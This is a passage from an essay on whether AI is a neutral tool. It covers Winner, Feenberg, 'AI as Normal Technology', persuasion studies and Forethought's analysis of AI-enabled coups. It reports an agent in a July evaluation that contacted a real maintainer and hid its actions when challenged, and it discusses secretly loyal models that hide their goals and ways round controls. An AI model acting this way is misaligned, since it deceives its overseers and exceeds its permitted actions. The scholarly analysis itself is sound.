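Winner also argued that some technologies bring a particular form of authority with them, and that redesigning them would not change this. His clearest example is the atomic bomb. It is so destructive that whoever has one must keep it under a strict chain of command, in which subordinates cannot improvise. Control by an assembly would be unsafe, however good its members' intentions.

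He distinguished a strong version of this claim from a weak one. In the strong version, a technology *requires* a form of authority, so a single society that managed the technology without it would refute the claim. In the weak version, a technology is *strongly compatible* with a form of authority, meaning that other arrangements are possible but cost more or work less well. Advocates of solar power have often said that it suits local democratic control because a household or a town can own its panels. That could be true even though a monopoly could also own vast solar farms.

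The claim that a technology is compatible with a political system is weaker still, and it is almost uninformative, since a telephone is compatible with both democracy and dictatorship. When people say that AI "is compatible with" authoritarian rule, they usually mean something stronger, and it helps to ask whether they mean that AI makes such rule easier to maintain or that AI cannot work without it.

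Joerges notes that Winner's essay also distinguishes conditions internal to the workings of a technology from conditions external to them. A ship in a storm may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but that doesn't mean the ship's country needs such a leader. The United States has kept a strict chain of command over its nuclear weapons for decades while continuing to hold elections. Winner was aware of this, but he worried that the habits and secrecy of such a system might spread into the rest of government, even though the technology doesn't require it.

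### Why this is not determinism

Instrumentalists often reply that critics such as Winner are technological determinists, who believe that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society whether people like it or not. Winner rejected that view as naive. A low bridge can favour car owners even if its builders could have made it higher. Winner also rejected the opposite view, that only the surrounding social and economic system matters, because it leaves nothing to say about the technologies themselves.

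The philosopher Andrew Feenberg separated the question of whether technology is neutral from the question of whether people can steer its development. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he combined the answers into four positions.

| | People can steer technology | Technology follows its own course |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| **Technology carries values** | Critical theory | Substantivism |

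The thinkers Feenberg calls determinists believe that technical progress follows a fixed course but serves human needs in general, as some Marxists once believed. Substantivists agree that people cannot steer technology, but think it imposes its own way of life. The French writer Jacques Ellul is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* remarks that thinkers in this tradition tended to treat technology as monolithic, which may explain why they saw little room for choice.

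Feenberg himself holds that technology carries values and that people could choose different ones. His *On Guns and other Devices* discusses the slogan that Pitt used as his title. Asking only who pulled the trigger overlooks how life in a country where guns circulate freely differs from life in one that controls them strictly, even for people who never touch a gun.

But factories in capitalist and communist countries ended up looking similar, with managers giving orders and workers tending machines, which suggests that modern industry needs this kind of authority and that people can't choose otherwise. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, answers that the Soviet Union copied Western machines and management methods instead of developing its own industrial technology. Western owners had needed reliable work from people with no stake in the firm, so they chose designs that required less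 skill and allowed more supervision. Feenberg calls managers' freedom to make such choices without answering to the people below them "operational autonomy", and argues that managers can use it to select technology that preserves this freedom.

This is plausible, and the McCormick machines fit it well. But if the Soviet Union copied its factories, it never tested whether a different society would have invented different ones, so the Soviet case no longer counts as evidence for determinism but doesn't refute it either.

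### Neither an agent nor a neutral tool

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, four American scholars argued that large models are primarily a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than intelligent agents (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Most arguments about AI describe it as either an agent with its own purposes or a tool without any, and the four scholars argued that both descriptions miss what is important. Two of them, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, developed the political side of the idea in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026.

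A social technology, in their sense, is a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, such as a market or a bureaucracy. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, although people have always been tempted to talk as if they did, and they are not much like a hammer, which a person can pick up and put down. They argue that a language model is also a social technology because it connects its user with the huge number of people who wrote the texts in its training data, while giving the user the impression of dealing only with a machine.

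Markets and bureaucracies make large societies manageable by simplifying them. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, and a census reduces a person to a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call this "coarse-graining". It always discards information, and since people have different interests, some will lose more than others from what it leaves out.

Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Honest buyers and sellers both gained from this. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to lift the whole lot into a higher-priced grade. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

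Statistical models simplify too, and developers usually train them to do well on average. Farrell and Shalizi point out that this means accepting worse results in rare situations in exchange for better results in common ones. Some invented numbers for the minister's tax office show how this can happen without anyone wanting it. Of the 20 million returns, suppose that 200,000 come from people with unusual affairs, such as foster carers or workers who cross a border every day. The minister's engineers have two versions of the system:

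| | Errors on 19.8 million ordinary returns | Errors on 200,000 unusual returns | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% (198,000) | 10% (20,000) | 218,000 |
| Version B | 0.9% (178,200) | 18% (36,000) | 214,200 |

Version B makes fewer mistakes overall, so an engineer who looks only at the total will choose it. People with unusual affairs then suffer 80 percent more errors. A better model might reduce errors in both ordinary and unusual cases, and human clerks might do worse than either version. But whichever model the office has, someone must decide how much the unusual cases count, and no one can tell from the total alone that this decision was made.

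AI may not always help those at the top. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of China's ruling party, whose leaders have long struggled to find out what local officials are doing. When the leaders judged officials by economic statistics, the officials manipulated the statistics. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, officials can direct their staff to produce documents that will make the reports flattering. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know who will win, but their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using these models will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

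They also think power will probably be less centralised if small, cheap models can do most of what large ones can than if the large ones keep a decisive advantage.

This account is weak on agency. Farrell and Shalizi consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But the agent in the July test hid what it had done when someone challenged it, behaviour that seems to have no parallel in prices or census categories. They could reply, as a strict instrumentalist would, that the model had no motives of its own. Still, a theory based on markets and libraries gives little help in predicting such behaviour, and it might be better to treat "social technology" as one of several true descriptions of these systems.

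In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) start from a similar comparison but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that some advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, next to people, states and enterprises. In their view, earlier inventions amplified the power of people who already had it, whereas these systems exercise power themselves. The law already treats states and companies as actors because of their position and their effects, and they argue that systems which screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct flows of information now have comparable effects. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve rights.

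Both pairs of comparisons are with institutions, so the dispute narrows to whether an institution is an actor or only a pattern in what people do. For loans, the older description of the system as a tool still seems adequate. The bank chose the system, profits from it and can replace it, so the bank holds the power over a rejected applicant. Calling the system an actor becomes more useful where no one can say who made the decision, or where nobody could realistically withdraw the system.

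### What AI could satisfy, and what neutrality has left

Winner's claim about designs easily applies to AI. Some cases are deliberate. Farrell and Shalizi mention that Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which plainly takes one side of a political dispute. Unintended cases, like the tomato harvester, are probably more common. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) have already extended the argument from Moses's bridges to social media algorithms.

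His claim about whole technologies is harder to apply to AI, because nothing so far shows that AI *requires* concentrated authority. The cost of training the largest models favours rich organisations, but this shows only that AI is strongly compatible with concentrated authority, and cheaper models could weaken that connection. An argument like the one about the bomb would need a further premise, that some AI systems are so dangerous in anyone's hands that only a few people may be allowed to hold them. If that premise is true, even people who dislike concentrated control have a reason to support it. It would then be worth asking, as with the bomb, whether the control has to extend beyond how the system itself is handled.

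Whether AI strongly suits rule by a few depends largely on how far it can replace soldiers and officials, and therefore on how well it works as well as how its makers designed it.

A defender of neutrality can point out that a language model is a much better candidate for a neutral tool than a bench with spikes, since the same model can draft a tenant's complaint and the landlord's reply. It may even help the tenant more, because the landlord could already afford a lawyer. This is right, and it shows that a technology can favour people who started with less power. But a defender who argues this way concedes that the technology favours someone. The model treats both alike and still changes what each can do without help from others. By the same reasoning, a system that would obey any minister most benefits a minister who used to need 10,000 clerks.

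The defender can also say that people chose the design, so any bias in it is theirs. Heyndels would agree that people are responsible, since he thinks only human beings are proper targets of blame, and he worries that developers use talk of neutrality to escape it. But developers have less control over what a large model learns than Moses had over the height of a bridge. They choose the training data and the goals of training, but they often can't say which simplifications the model has learned, so they choose some of its biases only in the sense that they chose to release it.

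AI is easier to correct than concrete because developers can rewrite a model's hidden instructions in minutes. A defender of neutrality may therefore argue that if a design favours the wrong people, people should correct it. But those who can change the design are seldom those who suffer from it, and an operator can also easily make it worse without anyone noticing.

The farmers who sold their wheat in Chicago could not alter the grades either, but a political change helped them. In 1871 Illinois took grain inspection away from the city's Board of Trade, which the traders ran, and gave it to state officials. Any line between grades would still suit some sellers better than others, but the farmers could now vote for the government that appointed the inspectors.

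## The claim that institutions keep people in control: AI as normal technology

The Illinois farmers gained some say over the grading of their wheat because a legislature intervened. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI in a similar way, through the companies, professions, regulators and courts that decide how to use it. If they are right, their claim supplies the premise about institutions that the tool argument needs.

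Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They give an argument that people can stay in control, whereas Margaryan's version of the tool view relied mostly on the claim that people should.

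A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still have large effects. Their standard comparison is electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through countless human decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later companion piece, adds that powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone. For example, few observers expected chatbots to become people's companions. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2026) suggested to Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. From the other side, the writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to calling AI normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate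 title. Their main claim is about how a technology comes to affect society, and it doesn't depend on the word "normal".

### Four stages between a model and its effects

In their account, an advance in AI passes through four stages before it changes much. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates them with programming. A language model that can write code is a new capability. A code editor built around the model is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to fit. His example of this stage is software that people tailor extremely closely to their own needs.

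Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that does well on a test may make a poor product. As an example, the magazine Prospect cites the pair's work on sepsis-prediction systems that often failed when hospitals used them. Users then need time to learn, and institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Similarly, after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, American factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little until owners also rearranged the factory.

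Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives people many "points of leverage." In the example of the minister's tax office, the supplier can refuse to build a tool for picking out political opponents. The office can test the system on a few thousand returns first. Clerks can report that it handles foster carers badly, and the legislature can require a right of appeal in every case it decides.

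This argument is much better than the bare assertion that people decide how to use tools, because it specifies where they make those decisions. The July test is a difficult case for it, though, because the agent affected a real maintainer while the model was still under evaluation. It also matters who has control at each stage.

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) gives an example from the product stage. Researchers at Princeton had ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask it political questions from their own accounts. Before the 2026 midterm elections, 78 percent of its answers to people seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT. About a week after the election, none did. ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of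 576 before the election. The later questions asked whom people *should have* voted for, so the new wording may explain part of the change. Integrating an official source was still a sensible precaution that OpenAI could take without retraining a model, but the voters had no part in that decision.

Many of the delays in the chain exist because a lot of people have to agree before anything happens. In the tax office, these people would include procurement officers, lawyers, union representatives and the clerks themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such people as bottlenecks that slow AI down, but the minister also depends on their compliance. The institutional check on AI therefore consists partly of the people whom the system would replace.

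High error rates also delay adoption most among operators who need good results. McCormick accepted bad castings to get rid of a union, and a minister who mainly wants obedience might adopt AI before its error rate falls.

### Why a capable system need not be powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but hope to intervene so that a more capable system doesn't automatically become more powerful.

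The distinction clearly holds in some cases. Suppose the tax system becomes better than any inspector at detecting fraud. However capable it gets, it still can't read bank records that nobody has given it access to, and it can't fine anyone unless the law gives force to its decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. They argue that many limits on a system's power are external to it, and should be, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. It would still have to wait for people to test it, buy it, trust it and change their rules. Because these limits depend on the people and software that maintain them, a critic can answer that a sufficiently capable system might persuade people to lift them or find a way around them as the agent in July did.

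"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that human ability comes much more from mastery of tools than from biology. Since AI is one of those tools, the paper compares AI with people who also have AI, and predicts that the people will keep up in most areas. But by this measure, almost any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in human ability. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but engines are now so good that the player adds almost nothing. The pair would still win many games, but it would be odd to credit the player for those wins.

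Even where the comparison is fair, it doesn't distinguish between people. If AI makes people more capable, it makes those who have the most AI, or are best placed to use it, more capable than the rest.

### Control without alignment

Much safety research tries to prevent misaligned goals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without solving that problem, and that controlling it doesn't look particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough.

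Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's good intentions, if it had any, could prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender runs a legitimate business or a scam. It could judge better if it knew a great deal about the sender, but giving it that information would create new dangers, such as leaks of personal data. So they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters, and borrow methods from engineering and computer security.

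- *Least privilege* means giving a system only the access that its task requires. The tax system could read returns but not send demands for payment.
- *Audits* mean that someone examines what the system did. An outside office might recheck a sample of its decisions every month.
- *Fail-safes* put a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. If audits in one town suddenly tripled, the system would stop until a person had looked into it.

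The July test supports the first of these methods, since an agent without internet access could not have contacted the maintainer. But even AISI, which specialises in testing advanced models, ran that test without such limits. The methods may be hard to apply every day, particularly when customers are paying for agents that need no supervision.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help keep people in control, because a badly controlled system will make too many errors to be worth buying. That seems reasonable for a company that loses customers when its software fails, but it is less reassuring for a tax office, because taxpayers cannot switch to another one.

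A more basic problem is that these methods serve whoever administers them. If the minister sets the permissions, receives the audit reports and decides when to restart a halted system, the office can be tightly controlled without making the minister's opponents any safer. Better control may even help the minister, who no longer has to worry that the system will do something embarrassing. The same techniques could restrain the minister if, say, a judge had to approve access to certain files, but whether a judge has that role depends on the constitution rather than on computer security.

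### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to anyone who shares their understanding of cause and effect, which makes it hard to test. But they also make some specific predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". This is relevant to power because persuasion is one way a system without a body could act through people.

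The best evidence on how AI compares with trained persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments conducted with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

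| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

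AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

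In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

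The experiments refute the part of the prediction about trained people, at least for text. But agreeing with a policy does not mean acting against one's interest, and for most people neither does giving a few pence to a children's charity, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as low-stakes. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The prediction is closer to being about manipulation, while the experiments mostly measured persuasion, though some of the AI's reasons were false.

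Other experiments come closer to testing persuasion against self-interest, but they compare AI with weaker alternatives. In quizzes where wrong answers cost players money, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, misled players more effectively than ordinary online workers who were paid to do the same. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study of 10,101 people in which Gemini 3 Pro shifted choices about money, including investments in a fictional fund. That study compared Gemini with written information cards. The prediction, read strictly, is therefore still open.

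The evidence has weakened the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were few real tasks in which human limits matter as much as they do in chess, where computers win through speed. But speed mattered a great deal in typed persuasion. They could reply that their prediction allowed people some simple automated tools, while the debaters couldn't even paste in prepared text. A team with many prepared answers might well do better. But if people need another language model to close the gap, they may add little to its work, as a human player adds little to a chess computer's.

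### From the laboratory to the voter

A second study supports Narayanan and Kapoor more, although it doesn't test their prediction. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another spent the eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

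Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points. The study included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI beats them. But it does show that a chatbot changes people's attitudes much more when they sit through an argument than when they are going about their own business. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

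This is almost exactly the gap between capability and power. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had an effect outside studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could buy it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly do use AI to exchange messages with voters, so perhaps it doesn't work very well yet. This evidence covers ordinary politics, where people can end the conversation. It is less informative about an employee who has to read what the office AI system writes, or an engineer whose approval an AI agent needs.

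The persuasion results also matter for how power is distributed among people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to governments, companies and campaigns with the money to use the best systems, or to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. The suppliers would gain even if everyone had equal access. Cheap persuasion could instead benefit small charities and local activists who could never afford professional help. The AI follows instructions in each of these outcomes, and the experiments don't show which is most likely.

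### An argument between worldviews

The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is by Scott Alexander, an essayist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Alexander argues that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so we have no reason to think people are near the limit of possible accuracy. He would presumably say the same of persuasion. He also treats recursive self-improvement as central and is surprised that their essay barely mentions it.

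Narayanan and Kapoor respond that their critic is arguing from a different worldview, a set of assumptions, terms and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. Their claim was that trained teams with modest tools can forecast nearly as well as the available data allow, because forecasting has a fairly simple structure. They had never claimed that biology sets the limit. *AI 2027* asks them for a concrete scenario for 2035 or 2045, but they decline because they think very different futures are possible, depending on human choices.

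Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Alexander's point about evolution missed its target, and it's useful to know that the two sides mean different things by "human ability". But the idea of worldviews can also protect a position from evidence. They say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects however fast capabilities improve. That is consistent, and it means only evidence about effects can count against their view. To their credit, they want better measurements of how fast AI is spreading and have planned an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields.

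The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. On this view, humans will still have jobs only if there is something AI can't do. That is too strong, since people might keep some jobs for legal reasons or because customers prefer a human. But the argument does identify the main assumption behind the normal technology view, which is that some part of the work will always need people.

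*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Narayanan's own picture of the future. In an interview, he seemed to describe chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI systems that they consult like oracles. The post concludes that such systems would be close to general intelligence. Another worry, whatever the systems are called, is that an executive who approves everything they recommend keeps only formal control of the company.

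They had largely kept their position in 2026. In the July interview, Narayanan told Mounk that the changes would come over decades, not months or years, and that people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping them. Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, *At a glance*, lists a June essay arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and an August essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

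### Whose control?

In the world that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee, control is "primarily in the hands of people and organizations". The description leaves open which people and how many. It would fit a country where one family owned every AI system, as long as the family kept those systems under tight control.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists concentration of power as a systemic risk, along with inequality, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. It argues that if AI is normal technology, these risks matter much more than a machine takeover, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. This view is closer to that of people who fear obedient AI than to that of people who say AI is only a tool. It would be unfair to quote the paper as evidence that power will stay where it is.

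Some people who fear catastrophe want governments to limit who may develop or release the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would itself concentrate power in the few organisations with permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that such limits burden companies for harms that other people commit, and deprive the public of useful tools to stop a small number of bad actors. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and repair many kinds of damage. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell notes that their case against special measures for hypothetical catastrophes doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes.

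The objection to licensing a few companies is strong, but wide access to models doesn't necessarily spread power widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that capability isn't the same as power. Even if every taxpayer had the same model as the minister, only the minister would have 20 million tax files and the authority to order an audit. The model could help taxpayers write better appeals, which would be useful if there were an independent court to read them.

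Much depends on institutions that can refuse the operator, and those institutions often work through ordinary employees. Since 1998, US law has barred the president and most members of the cabinet from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and it requires any IRS employee who receives such a request to report it to the inspector general. If the request goes to an AI system, there may be no employee to report it. Congress could require the software to file the report instead, which is the sort of fix Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but someone other than the president would have to make sure nobody had turned the reporting off.

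## The claim that obedient AI lets a few people rule without the cooperation of many

The US law against presidential audit requests works only if an employee receives the request and reports it. Many political thinkers have believed that all government depends on people in this way, and that even the worst ruler needs many of them to cooperate. If so, obedient machines could remove a limit on power that predates written constitutions.

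### Rulers and the people who obey them

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (written about 1548), Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that the tyrant relies on his subjects, who supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. They don't need to attack him, because if they stop supporting him he will fall like a statue without its base.

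La Boétie also explained how a tyrant keeps this borrowed power. He thought palace guards were mostly for show, and said that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. In his account, five or six people who have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder keep him in place. Under them, 600 people profit, and those 600 have 6,000 under them who run the provinces and the finances, and so on until millions have some stake in the regime.

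Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume generalized the point in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Fear alone can't explain his power, because one man can overpower only a few others by his own strength.

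The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory that protesters could use. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions. He argued that all six depend on cooperation. Even sanctions do, because somebody has to carry out the punishment. The effect of disobedience on a ruler depends on how many people and institutions refuse, and on how much the ruler needs them.

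AI could reduce how much a ruler needs other people's cooperation. It could supply skills and labour, and also sanctions if it controlled weapons or robots. It couldn't directly supply authority, though a ruler with enough of the other sources of power might manage with less. Sharp also thought that rulers need more help as their control becomes more detailed. That fits a secret police force that depends on informers and clerks, but it would no longer hold if software read the files. Hume's premise that the governed have force on their side would also fail if a few people commanded enough machines.

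### What the theory leaves out

The standard criticism of Sharp is that he divides society into rulers and subjects and neglects the structures that connect them. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, gives bureaucracy as an example, since nearly everyone in it has both superiors and subordinates. Capitalism also fits this division badly, because the same workers may suffer from it and depend on it for their wages. In Iran, a largely nonviolent mass movement overthrew the shah in 1978–79, but the revolution soon turned into centralised repression, partly because the shah's bureaucracy and armed forces were still available to use. An automated state would presumably be even easier to take over, since new rulers wouldn't have to win over its staff.

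Sharp's picture also fits rulers with foreign support less well. Hungary's communist government lost control of the country in 1956, and Soviet tanks restored communist rule. Summy (1994), in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, questions the common criticism that nonviolent resistance fails against ruthless opponents. A ruler's ruthlessness may matter less than whether the ruler needs anything from the people resisting.

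People the ruler doesn't need can sometimes influence him through people he does need. The peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a "great chain of nonviolence" to deal with the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed. A prisoner may have no influence on a minister but some on a guard, whose complaints reach an officer, who knows someone in the ministry. If machines replace the guard and the officer, nobody is left to pass the complaint on.

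Another critic, Koen Koch, objected that modern states concentrate so much power in their own apparatus that losing popular support would hardly weaken a ruler. Martin replied that Koch had overlooked the people who staff that apparatus, such as police and soldiers, whose consent the ruler also needs. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010) adds prison guards, executioners and everyone who feeds, clothes and arms them. This is a good answer to Koch as long as people do the state's work, but he would be right if machines did much of it.

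### Bargains over soldiers and taxes

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly explains how rulers' dependence on people can produce lasting institutions as well as occasional revolts. Rulers needed men, money and supplies for their wars and had to get them from people who were reluctant to give them up. Force was expensive and provoked rebellions, so rulers also bargained. Few of them intended to create anything like democracy, but they accepted assemblies with a say over taxes. Later, when they conscripted large numbers of citizens instead of hiring mercenaries, they conceded wider political rights and public services.

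Tilly also observed that many states that became independent in the twentieth century got weapons and training from a great power. Their rulers built strong armies without having to bargain with the population, and those armies often came to dominate the country.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called paying tax "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay but know that the state may punish them if it catches them not paying. They are more willing to pay if they believe that the government will keep its promises and that other people are paying too. Rulers have good reason to encourage these beliefs, because chasing everyone who evades tax is expensive. Levi later found that consent to military service also depended partly on whether people thought the government was treating them fairly.

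The finance minister's AI system could examine all 20 million tax returns closely at little extra cost. Honest taxpayers would gain if more evaders paid. But a government that can cheaply catch every evader has less need to persuade anyone that its taxes are fair. It also has less need to offer soldiers anything if it has an army of machines.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that used to need many human supporters. Davidson and his coauthors have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and public administration, and that can control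 robots that could replace soldiers. In April 2025, they thought existing AI fell far short of this.

Much of their argument concerns *singular loyalty*, in which an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group and no one else. They don't expect this by default, because the public will press governments and companies to make their systems follow the law. But leaders have an interest in loyal systems even if they have no plan to seize power. A president who is commander-in-chief, for example, can plausibly demand that military robots follow his orders. If the designers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order even though nobody decided that they should.

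AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, serving one person while appearing to serve an institution. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely culprit, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might notice. Secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to the systems they help build, and an army could eventually buy some of those. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals, but when Forethought's report appeared, such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It will stay easy to discover only if auditors' methods improve as quickly as the methods for hiding a loyalty.

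The third danger is *exclusive access*, where a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, persuade or develop weapons, even if the government and the army had not automated anything. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI also took over the work of AI researchers, perhaps only a few executives or officials would need access to the newest systems. They could use those systems to create singular or secret loyalties elsewhere.

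Secret loyalty seems the most speculative, because it has to survive determined attempts to detect it. Singular loyalty requires no deception, only a leader who wants subordinates to obey him, as most leaders do.

A successful plotter could also do without La Boétie's chain of accomplices. Forethought points out that someone who began with human allies could later replace them all with AI, including the closest ones. A general who helps install an army of loyal machines therefore helps make himself unnecessary. He may see this in time and refuse, which gives some protection. But he may also conclude that another general will accept if he doesn't, and that being on the winning side is safer for now.

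### Why obedience makes it worse

None of this requires misaligned AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse may begin with a system that is working exactly as intended. A system that obeys more reliably places fewer limits on whoever gives the orders.

Misalignment could still matter. Forethought considers a leader who uses AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and who might seize power and then lose it to them. But someone planning a coup would probably avoid a system that was obviously unreliable. So making AI follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better tool for a coup, unless developers also teach it to refuse some instructions.

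It is hard to decide which instructions a military AI system should refuse. According to Forethought, today's systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. An autonomous system that could resist a coup would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that his order was lawful. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about whether an order is lawful. Military planners will be understandably reluctant to buy weapons that can overrule officers on legal questions, and people who remember the AI agent that attacked a software project in July 2026 may be reluctant too. But if a system never refuses, whether it is used lawfully depends entirely on the person giving the orders.

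### A thousand agents

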